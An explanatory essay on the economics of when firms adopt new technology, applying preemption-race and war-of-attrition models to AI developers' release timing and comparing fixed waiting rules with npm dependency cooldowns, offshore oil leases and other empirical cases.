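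Weeds's formulas can show how much uncertainty matters. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent, the patent's value has no expected growth and a project takes ten years on average to succeed. With volatility of 30 per cent, a lone firm should start when the patent is worth 3.8 times the cost of the research. With a rival, a race is the only possible outcome, and the first firm starts at 1.9 times the cost, not far above the break-even level of 1.5.

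With volatility of 60 per cent, the two firms can both wait until the patent is worth 13.5 times the cost, whereas a lone firm would start at 8.1 times. Competition lengthens the wait in this case because each firm expects that if it starts, its rival will immediately join in and halve its chance of winning. But a race is still an equilibrium, and in a race the first firm would start when the patent is worth 2.9 times the cost.

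Mason and Weeds (2009) generalise the comparison in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*. As uncertainty grows, the threshold for investing rises without limit for a lone firm but usually has a ceiling for the leader in a race. If the leader earns 75 per cent of a lone firm's income after the rival arrives, and the rival earns 50 per cent, the leader's threshold never exceeds four times the break-even level. In another of their examples, the leader still earns 75 per cent, a later rival earns 60 per cent, and two firms that invest together earn 80 per cent each. The firms can then wait together only if volatility is above about 34 per cent.

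The result changes when a leader's advantage lasts, so that it keeps more after the rival arrives than it would earn if both invested at the same time. In Mason and Weeds's calculations, firms then race to invest first at every level of uncertainty. Qi's market meets this condition, since a leader keeps 70 per cent and firms that release together get 50 per cent each. Mason and Weeds expect preemption in contests between incompatible systems and in industries with large economies of scale. They also expect it in patent races, which seems at odds with Weeds's earlier result. The results may differ because in Weeds's model a firm gains only a temporary advantage by *starting* first, since a rival that joins before the discovery is equally likely to make it.

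Uncertainty can also disrupt a joint wait. Steg points out that while two firms wait for profitability to reach its best level, it may fall back to a level where each wants to move before the other.

For AI, this means that great uncertainty about a model's value does not by itself make developers patient.

### When a firm doubts that its rival can go first

In the models so far, each firm knows what the other can do. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, assumes instead that a rival might be an innovator, which can adopt first, or an imitator, which can only copy. Each firm knows only its own type.

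Even a little doubt of this kind preserves some of the gains from waiting. Suppose everyone expects firm A to adopt at the preemption date if it is an innovator. If A has not adopted by then, firm B concludes that A is an imitator and that B can safely wait for the best date to lead. But then A would gain by holding back even if it is an innovator, because B would wait too. In equilibrium, both innovators wait for a time after the preemption date and then adopt at random moments. As time passes without an adoption, each becomes more confident that the other is an imitator.

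Hendricks gives a formula for the length of this quiet period when the payoffs rise in straight lines. As a share of the time between the preemption date and the leader's best date, it is

q^((a − b)/a)

where q is the chance that a rival is an imitator, a is the rate at which the value of leading rises and b is the rate at which the value of following rises. If q is only 1 per cent but b is 90 per cent of a, the firms wait for 63 per cent of the period. If the value of following does not rise at all, they wait for only 1 per cent of it.

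Qi's example is close to that second case, because a follower gets 0.21 whenever the leader releases. Under Hendricks's method, with Qi's functions, a 10 per cent chance that the rival is an imitator would delay the earliest release only from 0.38 to 0.45, and even a 50 per cent chance would delay it only to 0.81. The leading AI developers have often released ahead of one another, so they probably have little doubt that their rivals can do it again.

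Some experimental evidence suggests that people hold back more than the simple theory predicts. Hendricks cites an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey with the centipede game, in which two players take turns and either can end the game by moving first. In theory, the first player should end it at once, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain the results well by assuming that players saw a small chance that their opponent was an altruist who would not move first. But the players were individuals in a laboratory, and a company with investors and a board may be less inclined to believe that its rival will hold back.

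Hendricks's result also implies that transparency could shorten the wait where doubt about rivals had been keeping developers patient. If developers had to publish what their unreleased models could do, each would know more about whether its rivals were able to move first. A separate reason to wait is that a rival's release may reveal whether the technology works.

### What an announced date is worth

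Suppose both developers in Qi's example announce that they will not release before 2.40. If the announcements are binding, each developer gets 0.36 instead of the 0.21 it would get in a race, so both have a selfish reason to want the rule. If they can change the date, each would gain by releasing just before 2.40, and the race begins again. Qi concludes that firms would ignore such announcements and that the first release would still come at 0.38.

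A penalty can make the date credible if rivals can see a breach. In the example, a developer gains about 0.14 by breaking the joint wait at the last moment, so it will keep to the agreement only if the penalty exceeds that gain, which is about 40 per cent of what it earns by waiting. A fine, a lost contract or damage to its reputation could be large enough, but mild embarrassment would not be. If the first to release got a 55 per cent share, the penalty would need to be only a quarter as large.

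If one of two developers, A, makes a binding promise on its own not to release before 2.40, the other, B, no longer needs to hurry and can wait until just before that date. The first model to reach the public then has a quality of 91 per cent instead of 32 per cent. A gets 0.21, the same as in the race, so it loses nothing by waiting. But B gets 0.50, and A might reasonably worry that B will use the difference to try to win the next race.

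With a third developer, A can no longer delay the first release by binding itself, because B and C still race each other. Under Qi's assumptions, the first release still comes at 0.17. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause when its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Qi quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead. His view is consistent with the three-firm version of the model. The episode also shows why rivals may put little weight on a promise that its maker can withdraw.

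An announcement that firms can revise is more useful where a joint wait is already an equilibrium, as in Steg's second set of numbers. There, both firms would rather adopt together in year 35.2, but either might adopt early for fear that the other will. Weeds describes this as attack as a means of defence and considers it somewhat irrational. If one firm announces year 35.2 and the other believes it, neither gains by moving earlier, so no penalty is needed. Each firm would still need to see quickly whether the other had adopted.

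## How learning from early adopters lengthens the wait

In Qi's race, the developer that releases second loses most of the market and gets nothing in return. But developers can also learn from a rival's release. If the rival's new model turns out to introduce security holes into its customers' code, a developer with a similar model can learn this without harming its own customers. Each firm may then want another to go first, just as an oil company may delay drilling until the owner of the neighbouring tract has sunk a well. This free-riding counteracts the incentive to preempt rivals, and it can leave every firm waiting for the others.

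### Two firms that watch each other

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, studied this motive on its own. In their model, a firm's profit depends on whether the technology is good and not on what other firms do, so being first brings no reward. Each firm has some private information, which the others can infer only from whether it invests.

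A two-firm example with invented numbers shows the problem. A technology is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A firm that adopts it gains 30 if it is safe and loses 70 if it isn't. Each firm runs a private test that is right 80 per cent of the time, and the two tests' errors are independent. After a bad result, a firm should never adopt. After a good one, the technology is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and adopting it gains the firm 10 on average.

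Firm A could do better if it also knew firm B's result. If A's result is good, it can expect B's to be good 68 per cent of the time, and adopting is then worth 24.1. If B's is bad, the two results cancel out and adopting would lose 20. Using both results is therefore worth 16.4 to A, or 14.9 if it has to wait a year for B's at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If A expects B to adopt as soon as B gets a good result, A should wait to see whether B adopts. But B can reason the same way about A, and if both wait, neither learns the other's result.

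In equilibrium, a firm with a good result adopts at once 67 per cent of the time and otherwise waits. At that rate, waiting is worth 10, the same as adopting. A firm that waits and sees no adoption gives up for good, because its rival's result is probably bad. If both firms had good results, the technology is 94 per cent likely to be safe, but there is an 11 per cent chance that both wait and then abandon it.

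Each firm ends up with an expected gain of 10, the same as if it could not see the other. Ohio State University lecture notes on the model give the general result that losses from delay cancel out everything firms gain by learning from each other. With very many firms, hardly anyone invests at first, and then investment either surges or collapses. If firms also lose little by waiting, they almost never invest in a bad technology, because nobody invests until they are nearly sure, but they may still all abandon a good one.

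Firms are less likely to wait when delay loses them more of the gain from adopting. If waiting lost them a third of that gain, as a 60-day wait would for a model with a six-month life, each firm with a good result would adopt immediately 91 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that a law makes both firms wait a year. When the year ends, each still knows only its own test result, and they start watching each other again a year late. The expected gain falls from 10 to about 9.1. Identical fixed waits produce no information from users because nobody is using the technology. A fixed wait is attractive among competitors because it applies equally to everyone, but here that is a drawback. If A could adopt at once and B had to wait a year, A would get 10 and B 14.9.

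Publishing the test results would be better still, since each firm with a good result could then expect 16.4 without delay. Neither firm in Chamley and Gale's model loses when the other succeeds, so neither would have a reason to object, but competing AI developers might object.

### Two AI developers with similar systems

When going first brings a larger market share and going second brings information, firms enter either a preemption race or a war of attrition, in which each tries to outwait the other. Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, reached this result for two firms considering a risky project. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study the same trade-off for two AI developers.

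The model has two periods. Each developer can launch its system in the first period, in the second, or never. A safe system earns a profit in every period. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as it launches, and the developer pays for part of the harm and then withdraws the system. A developer that holds back in the first period tests its system instead. The test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. Only the developer sees the test result, whereas everyone learns from a launch whether the system is safe.

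The two systems may also share faults, because developers use similar methods and often build on the same underlying models. If one system proves unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too. Finally, a developer that launches first keeps more than half of the market if its rival arrives in the second period.

Suppose a developer alone in the market earns 100 per period from a safe system and loses 100 from an unsafe one. Each system has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the test catches every fault. A developer that launches alone in the first period loses 10 on average in that period. If both developers launch, they split the market and each loses 5 on average. Their combined payoff would be highest if both waited for their test results.

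A developer might still launch early to win a larger market share later. This helps only if both systems turn out to be safe, since otherwise they never compete in the second period. The chance that both are safe is 20 per cent if their risks are unrelated, but 45 per cent if they share all the same faults. If the leader keeps 70 per cent of the market, it gets 20 more than under an equal split, so launching early gains it 4 on average with unrelated risks and 9 with shared faults. A developer will launch only if this gain is above 10 when its rival is waiting, or above 5 when it expects its rival to launch.

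The table shows each developer's expected profit over both periods.

| Case | Both wait | Both launch early | Only one launches early | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated risks, leader keeps 70 per cent | 34.9 each | 29.9 each | 28.9 for the leader, 30.8 for the other | Both wait |
| Identical risks, leader keeps 70 per cent | 22.5 each | 17.5 each | 21.5 for the leader, 13.5 for the other | Both wait or both launch |
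| Identical risks, leader keeps 80 per cent | 22.5 each | 17.5 each | 26.0 for the leader, 9.0 for the other | Both launch |

In the last row, both developers launch early although both would earn more by waiting, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. A binding rule against launching in the first period would raise each developer's profit from 17.5 to 22.5. A rule that was announced but not binding would fail, because either developer could gain 3.5 by breaking it.

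In the middle row, either outcome is possible. A developer that expects its rival to wait should also wait, but one that expects its rival to launch gets 17.5 by launching too and 13.5 by waiting. Choi and colleagues describe such a race as driven by fear of missing out. A developer loses less by joining an early launch than by leading one, because the two developers share the first-period loss. Here a date would be enough to prevent the race if both developers believed it, as in Steg's example of a joint wait.

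### When each developer waits for the other

Free-riding appears when the tests are worse and the leader's advantage is smaller. Suppose the test misses 30 per cent of unsafe systems, each system has a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the leader keeps only 55 per cent of the market. The two systems have identical risks, so a single launch shows whether both are safe.

If both developers launch early, each expects a payoff of 10. If both wait, each expects only 4.7, because their tests may miss a fault. If one launches while the other waits and watches, the launcher gets 2 and the watcher gets 18. Each developer therefore does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4.7, an outcome Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry.

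Similarity between the systems thus strengthens both the pressure to move early and the pressure to wait. An early lead becomes more valuable because both systems are more likely to survive and compete, while a rival's experience becomes more informative. Better tests also have a mixed effect. They give a developer more reason to wait, but leave it less to learn from its rival, which removes one reason to hold back.

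Choi and colleagues calculate the levels of risk at which each problem can arise, assuming that an unsafe system costs its developer one period's profit and that the two periods count equally. If the chance of an unsafe system is below 50 per cent, both developers launch at once, which also maximises their joint profit. If the leader keeps 70 per cent of the market, a race is possible when the chance is between 50 and about 58 per cent, and too few developers may launch when it is between about 58 and 73 per cent. At higher levels of risk, neither launches in the first period, whether or not they cooperate.

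These ranges assume that, where there are two equilibria, developers settle on the one that is better for both. If they don't, fear of missing out can cause races at higher levels of risk too. The percentages are high because the developer loses little in a catastrophe. If a catastrophe cost the developer 99 periods' profit, an early launch would lose money on average once the chance of catastrophe exceeded 1 per cent.

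Entry is "insufficient" only from the developers' point of view, and free-riding may protect the public when the technology is dangerous. In the free-riding example, the chance of a catastrophe is 60 per cent if both developers launch early but about 31 per cent if both wait and test. The public is better off with the delay if a catastrophe does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a safe system does good in one period. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that society does best if neither developer launches in the first period, provided the possible harm is large enough and later periods don't count for much more than earlier ones.

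The same caution applies where the model shows no distortion, because two developers that launch at once may be maximising their joint profit while ignoring most of the harm. Choi and colleagues would correct this by making each developer pay for a share of the harm equal to its share of the benefit. If customers gain twice as much as the developer makes in profit, the developer receives a third of the benefit and would pay for a third of the harm.

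That would still leave the race between developers. Choi and colleagues suggest shrinking the leader's advantage, for example through public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They also want AI systems to be less alike. These aims could conflict, because systems built on the same open model will probably share its faults. They conclude that direct regulation based on risk assessment may be necessary, since fear of missing out is hard to remove.

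In Choi and colleagues' model, a ban on first-period launches would work as a fixed waiting rule, but it would help only because of the testing. If the tests caught nothing, the wait would only postpone the catastrophe. The model also assumes that every developer tests during the wait, and the researchers leave the decision to spend money on safety for future work. When the two periods count equally and the test catches fewer than half of unsafe systems, even a developer without rivals would launch immediately or never, rather than wait for the test.

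For a rule about internal deployment, free-riding probably matters much less than racing. Rivals can see how a public launch goes, but they may never hear how well a developer's model behaved in-house. Moving first still brings an advantage, and Choi and colleagues list faster research with better internal models as one source of it. A developer deciding when to use a new model for AI research therefore has little reason to wait and learn from its rivals, and a strong reason to hurry.

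### The cooldown before installing new software

Programmers already use short fixed waits. Most software relies on packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as npm, the main registry for JavaScript. An attacker who steals a package maintainer's login can publish a malicious new version, and automated tools may install it within minutes.

In September 2025, an attacker did this with chalk, debug and around a dozen other npm packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes how the added code rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses and npm removed it after roughly two hours. In March 2026, another attacker published malicious versions of axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads. Those versions were available for about three hours, according to Datadog's *The case for dependency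 cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026). Datadog, a software monitoring company, also found that half of the organisations it examined had used at least one package version within a day of its release.

A *cooldown* is a fixed waiting period during which the installing tool ignores a new software version. After three days, for example, somebody has usually found and removed the malicious versions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for no more than two and a half days. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40.

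These waits are short, but long compared with the time the news takes to arrive. One day is almost eight times the median life of a malicious release. The sample may make cooldowns look more effective than they are, because Santos-Grueiro drew the attacks from public accounts, which omit attacks that nobody has noticed.

Santos-Grueiro also tested a check based on evidence of how a release was published instead of how long ago. Some releases carry records showing that the project's usual automated process published them. pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, can refuse any release whose records are weaker than those of an earlier release. This check flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, far fewer than the one-day wait kept out. But those 17 included all five that the wait would have missed, so using both would have stopped all 41.

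For this kind of danger, a crude wait did better than the check, which was badly targeted, easier to fool and more disruptive. Attackers could have got 15 of the 17 releases past the check by adding records of their own. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages with the check on, 16 failed, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

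### How long programmers wait

In July 2025, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, added an optional cooldown to Dependabot, its tool for proposing package updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them, or about 9 per cent, had adopted a cooldown. The general waits they set ranged from 2 to 42 days, and 64 per cent were exactly seven days.

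The seven-day wait seems to be partly a convention. Of the 75 projects that adopted a cooldown purely for security, 43 did so because an automated checker had warned them, and one such checker, zizmor, flags any wait under seven days as too short. Fewer than one in ten settings had separate waits for large and small updates, and some projects that began with separate waits later removed them. Projects that changed the general wait always lengthened it. None of the 135 projects had given up cooldowns by the end of the study.

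In 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot. It chose three days because most attacks on popular packages are discovered sooner, and a longer wait would delay useful updates. pnpm's default is one day, but it allows a newer release if no older one fits the request. Defaults range from one day to seven, which is consistent with the earlier finding that a firm loses little if its wait is slightly too long or too short. By Santos-Grueiro's figures, extending the wait from one day to seven stops only four more releases.

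Programmers wait voluntarily because they gain very little by being first to install a routine update. Their willingness to adopt cooldowns is therefore weak evidence that competing AI developers would do the same.

The main drawback of a cooldown is that it also delays fixes. The sceptical post *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that users wait longer for ordinary bug fixes and for patches to known security holes. When attackers already know about a hole, users stay exposed until they install the update that closes it. Dependabot's default cooldown therefore applies only to ordinary updates, and security updates go through immediately. Willison's note on *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025) recommends that users also watch release notes and security advisories.

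This exemption works only if somebody has recognised and labelled the fix. A minor repair may close a serious security hole without anyone saying so. An attacker could also spread false reports of a vulnerability so that users override the wait and install the malicious version at once.

Attackers can adapt to the wait. Datadog expects some to write code that stays inactive until it ends. GitHub accepts that a wait does little against dormant backdoors or sabotage by a package's own maintainer. In the case of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, an attacker spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust before adding a backdoor. A fixed wait works best against dangers that appear quickly and do not depend on the date.

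### Who has to go first

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that the wait works only because other people skip it, and writes, "I don't want my security to depend on someone else getting hacked first." Those who have not set a cooldown become unpaid testers, and an attack on them warns everyone else in time.

If only victims could find an attack, universal cooldowns would be self-defeating, as identical waits are in the two-firm example. Suppose users take three hours after installing to notice something wrong. If everyone waits three days, they discover the attack three days and three hours after release, when everyone has already installed it.

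William Woodruff, who wrote the post that popularised cooldowns, replied to Paterson on the forum Lobsters. He accepts that cooldowns are a form of free-riding, but says users are free-riding on security companies, which scan new packages because they earn money by finding malicious code quickly. He says scanning firms discovered the attacks on the packages Trivy and LiteLLM, and that although there were victims, the discovery didn't depend on them. If he is right, these companies will still report malicious code within hours even if everyone waits three days.

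The main question is therefore who finds the attacks. Woodruff's examples support him, but he gives no count across all known attacks, and Santos-Grueiro measured how long malicious releases stayed online, not who found them. The question also matters for AI, because a wait is like a cooldown with scanners if outside testers can examine the new model, but depends on how hard the developer looks if only the developer has access.

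Paterson answered that, if scanners find the attacks, the victims suffer for nothing. A company that waits two weeks is safe, while someone who types an install command at the wrong moment bears a greater risk they never chose. Another participant in the discussion thought that even people who install at once benefit when most users wait, because an attack then reaches fewer machines and brings in less money, so attackers have less reason to try.

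Paterson proposes making the registry wait instead of the user. A new version would enter a queue when its maintainer publishes it, and the public could download it only some days later. Meanwhile, scanners and volunteers could examine it. The registry would also notify the package's maintainers, who would recognise at once a release that none of them had made. Everyone would get the same protection without changing any settings. In a related debate about the proposal *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, one participant imagined a similar "held for review" stage visible only to security scanners.

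Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already does something like this. New packages wait a minimum of 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" collection. Debian still has early adopters, but they are volunteers who choose to get packages sooner by using its "unstable" collection.

Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better, but he thinks it would be much harder to organise. Cooldowns let each user decide when to make an exception for an urgent fix, whereas a registry with a queue would have to decide for every package, and the people who run registries are reluctant to take on that work. Paterson points out that Debian has managed it for decades, and suggests that registries could charge companies for a faster security review. But Debian accepts packages only from a limited group of trusted maintainers, while anyone can publish on npm or its Python equivalent, PyPI.

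## How long firms have waited in practice

A programmer who sets a seven-day cooldown writes down the length of the wait in advance. But most records of adoption show only when a technology became available and when a firm or country began to use it. Those dates are often decades apart.

### From invention to use

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated an average adoption lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. A later World Intellectual Property Organization paper, *How do new technologies diffuse*, found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies, including newer information technology and sustainable energy, in 139 countries.

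These lags are estimates, because for many countries nobody recorded when a technology first came into real use. Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the shape of the growth that followed. In their model, a technology is a stream of improved versions. The first few versions a country adopts raise its productivity much more than later ones do, so use grows quickly at first and then slows. If growth is slowing faster in one country than in another at the same time, the first country probably started later. For steam and motor ships, the estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

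Their 2008 draft lists the average lag for each technology and how far the United States differed from it.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag across countries | Lag in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 years | 25 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 years | 20 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 years | 15 years |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 16 years | 8 years |
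| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 years | 10 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 8 years |
| MRI scanners | 1977 | 5 years | 3 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 years | 5 years |

For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average lag before countries adopted it was 4.3 years shorter. Part of this trend is probably an artefact. The data end in 2003 and include a country only if it has more than ten yearly observations, which excludes almost any country that took much more than ten years to adopt the internet. 99 per cent of the estimated internet lags are 11 years or less. This problem affects the figures for the United States less, because it adopted early, and they still mostly fall over time. But the trend can't continue, since a straight line through these figures would reach a lag of zero for technologies invented soon after 2000.

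The estimates are also rough. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology, but discarded almost a third of them because the method dated adoption to more than ten years before the technology was invented.

A country may adopt a technology late because it lacks money, is at war or has no use for it yet, without any firm holding back to learn more. Even in a rich country, the national lag can differ a lot from how long firms wait. The model puts the American lag for oxygen steelmaking at 8 years, but no major American producer adopted the process for 15 years. According to Hoppe, 12 per cent of American steel capacity used it in 1968 and 80 per cent did by 1980.

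Even a firm's own adoption date doesn't show how the firm chose it. A firm that installs a machine two years after it comes on the market may have decided at the start to wait two years, or it may have waited for a price or a test result that happened to arrive then. It may also have spent the two years raising the money, or not have heard of the machine until the month before.

Researchers can sometimes tell these cases apart by comparing many firms. If firms follow a fixed date, their adoptions should bunch around it whatever else happens. If they follow a trigger, the dates should move when prices or news change. Rivalry is harder to detect because competing firms usually face the same prices and hear the same news. Hoppe found in 2002 that empirical studies had few explicit links to theories of timing, and called for more studies that test particular models.

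### When a competitor adopts first

In a preemption race, the follower often adopts years after the leader. When rivals are instead waiting jointly, the others respond immediately once one firm adopts. The evidence from newspapers looks more like a race, while that from American banks looks more like the end of a joint wait.

Hannan and McDowell (1987) studied when banks installed cash machines. They estimated that a bank without the machines was more likely to adopt them in a given period (a higher hazard rate) once its rivals had done so. Banks had reason to worry about rivals' machines. *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure* (Hannan and McDowell, 1990) found that banks had some success in using them to take customers from competitors.

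But banks in the same town also share customers, wages and rents, so anything that made a cash machine worthwhile for one bank probably made it worthwhile for its neighbours soon afterwards, even if they ignored one another. Banks had other reasons to adopt too. Saloner and Shepard (1995), in *Adoption of Technologies with Network Effects*, used data from 1972 to 1979 and found that banks with more branches adopted sooner, as one would expect if customers value a machine network more when it has more locations. The finding about rivals is therefore good evidence that banks adopted close together, but weaker evidence that any of them adopted earlier than it wanted to.

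Newspapers give a clearer comparison because most American towns had one paper and a few had two. *The Adoption of Offset Presses in the Daily Newspaper Industry* (Genesove 1999) tracks the move from letterpress to offset printing, which gave sharper pictures but used more expensive ink and wasted more paper. The data cover 1964 to 1977 and include 1,232 papers that were alone in their market and 124 that faced one rival. The share of papers using offset rose from about 6 per cent to two-thirds over the period.

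Switching presses was a large and irreversible decision for a newspaper. In 1972, a press for a newspaper selling 50,000 to 100,000 copies cost about $1.2 million, roughly a tenth of the newspaper's yearly revenue. It took around two years to install and could last 15 to 40 years.

Large newspapers generally switched later because the early offset presses were slow. A paper with a circulation of 100,000 adopted about six years after one with a circulation of 10,000. But in towns with two competing papers, the smaller paper switched about four years after the larger one. Based on size alone, it should have switched about two years before the larger one.

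Genesove's findings fit only half of preemption theory, which predicts that in a town with two newspapers, the first to adopt will do so earlier than a similar newspaper with no rival, and the second will do so later. He found that the larger newspaper adopted at about the same time as a similar one with no rival, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lead of up to nine months. The smaller newspaper adopted about five years later than a similar one with no rival. A newspaper whose rival had already switched was also much less likely to switch in any given year, the opposite of what happened among banks.

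Genesove also considers whether the delay occurred because small papers expected to close. The number of towns with two competing papers halved during the period, and a small paper that expected to close would not buy a press that lasts for decades. If this were the main reason for the delay, the surviving paper should have become more willing to invest after its rival closed. Instead it seems to have become less willing, as one would expect once it had no rival to preempt. But this estimate could easily be due to chance, and Genesove describes the whole study as very preliminary.

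In Genesove's view, the two-year installation time also ruled out a long joint wait among newspapers, since a paper that saw its rival order a press would still be two years behind. An AI developer with a finished model, by contrast, can release it or start using it in-house within days of learning that a rival has done so. This makes a joint wait more plausible, as long as developers learn of their rivals' moves.

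Competition can change adoption dates even if no firm tries to adopt before its rivals. A hospital that buys a scanner may take patients from the hospital across town, and this *business stealing* affects what each gains by buying, even if both committed to their dates in advance. In Steg's race, adding preemption brings the first adoption forward from 15.0 years to 7.2.

*The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI* (Schmidt-Dengler, 2006) separates the effects of business stealing and preemption on when American hospitals bought MRI scanners. The paper uses differences between hospitals in adoption dates, competition and demand to estimate the profits and costs in a model of the timing decision, then recalculates the dates with parts of the competition removed. Competition changed adoption times and profits substantially, mostly through business stealing. Preemption accounted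 for a significant but small share of the change.

These estimates depend on the model being right, since nobody observed the same hospitals without rivals. Still, this study comes closest to measuring how far preemption shifts adoption dates, and it suggests a much smaller effect than the numerical examples do. A hospital that bought its scanner second could still treat many patients with it.

Preemption seems to matter more when moving early can keep a rival out altogether. Gil, Houde and colleagues studied American drive-in cinemas between 1945 and 1957 in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*. In small and large markets, potential entrants could predict fairly well how many cinemas would eventually open, so opening early would not change the outcome. In medium-sized markets, they were less sure of the number, and opening early might deter a competitor.

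Early openings varied unevenly with market size, as this reasoning predicts. Gil, Houde and colleagues estimate that strategic motives raised the number of early entrants by as much as 50 per cent in medium-sized markets. The rush brought openings forward but did not change the number of cinemas in the long run.

Firms may also overestimate what they gain by going first. Hoppe cites work by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets, which found that almost half of the pioneers failed and that later entrants did better on average. Earlier studies found larger advantages for pioneers but left out many that had failed. However, a study of 112 new industrial products in France found that followers did better the sooner they entered. Hoppe also cites Weiss's study of circuit-board manufacturers, which found that firms with more skill and knowledge were less likely to adopt a new process early. This is mildly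 encouraging for AI, because the leading developers are also among those best able to evaluate a new model. The comparison is limited, though, because the circuit-board makers were deciding whether to buy a process from someone else.

### Oil leases with an expiry date

Offshore oil leases are one of the few cases where the records include both a deadline and an adoption date. The US government auctioned drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico tract by tract. A firm that won a tract had five years to start exploring, or it lost the lease. Neighbouring tracts often had similar geology, so a firm could learn something about its own chances of finding oil from a neighbour's well.

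In *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, Hendricks and Porter (1996) followed 2,255 leases sold between 1954 and 1979. The average winning bid was about $6 million in 1972 dollars, an unsuccessful exploration cost a further $1.5 million, and only half of the explored tracts produced oil or gas worth selling.

Firms often drilled soon after the sale and less often in the middle of the lease. The drilling rate then rose sharply, peaking in the twentieth and last quarter. The pattern was similar whether firms had few neighbours or many. The table shows the share of the remaining undrilled tracts that firms drilled in each year of the lease.

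| Year of the lease | Areas with up to 10 tracts | Areas with more than 20 tracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 2 | 25 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 3 | 19 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 4 | 14 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 5 | 35 per cent | 30 per cent |

Firms never drilled about a quarter of the tracts, even though they had paid an average of nearly $3 million for each of these.

Hendricks and Porter explain the pattern as a war of attrition. Suppose two firms own neighbouring tracts and each would gain V on average by drilling at once. A firm that waits to see the other's result gains W, which is more than V because it can avoid drilling if the news is bad. Let β be the value today of a dollar received one quarter later. Each firm is willing to drill or wait only if the chance that its neighbour drills in the current quarter is

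q = (1 − β)V / (β(W − V))

Each firm's chance of drilling in a given quarter is what it loses by waiting a quarter for its money, (1 − β)V, divided by what it gains if its neighbour drills first, W − V. Hendricks and Porter put V at $3.65 million and β at 0.99. Seeing the neighbour's result saves a firm the $1.5 million cost of drilling about half the time, so W − V is about $0.75 million. Each firm therefore has only about a 5 per cent chance of drilling in a given quarter. Over a five-year lease, there is a 15 per cent chance that both firms hold out until the last quarter and then drill at the same time, without seeing each other's results.

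Each firm can expect $3.65 million from this contest, the same as it would get by drilling on the first day. If they agreed that one would drill immediately and the other would wait one quarter for the result, together they could expect about $8.0 million instead of $7.3 million.

By the same formula, the chance that both firms wait until the last quarter falls as the lease gets longer, because there are more earlier quarters in which either might give in. It would be about 74 per cent with a one-year lease and about 2 per cent with a ten-year lease.

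A rush at the end doesn't by itself prove that firms were waiting for each other, because a firm with no neighbours might also wait for oil prices to rise and then drill just before its rights expired. But real oil and gas prices hardly changed during most of the period, so there was little to gain by watching them. Firms also seem to have learned from their neighbours. The size of a firm's bid predicted fairly well whether it would drill early in the lease, but over time the bid mattered less and the results of nearby wells mattered more.

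Hendricks and Porter also looked for signs of cooperation. Drilling a well takes about three months, so firms that coordinated could explore a small area one well at a time and finish long before the leases expired. Drilling ended before the fifth year in about two-thirds of areas with up to ten tracts, but continued into the fifth year in 23 of the 30 areas with more than 20 tracts. Hendricks and Porter conclude that firms may have coordinated where there were very few tracts, but generally did not.

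Lin (2019) points out that firms with fixed-term leases explore too little at the beginning when they can learn from their neighbours. The government set the deadline to make firms explore, but many spent most of the term waiting for somebody else to explore first.

The rush to drill at the end of a lease is an imperfect guide to how AI developers would act under a waiting rule. A lease sets the latest date on which a firm may act, while a waiting rule would set the earliest, so a developer would not lose its model by waiting another week after the wait ended. The firms that drilled in the same final quarter are a clearer parallel, because developers under identical waits would also start together without learning from each other's use.

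### Whether firms wait long enough

Firms that understand the option value of waiting should drill less when future oil prices become more uncertain. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, tested this with oil drilling in Texas. Kellogg measured uncertainty using the prices of options on oil futures, which depend on how much traders expect the oil price to swing and which firms could have seen at the time. Drilling responded to changes in this measure about as much as real-options theory predicts. Kellogg also calculated that a firm that ignored these changes would have lost a significant amount of money.

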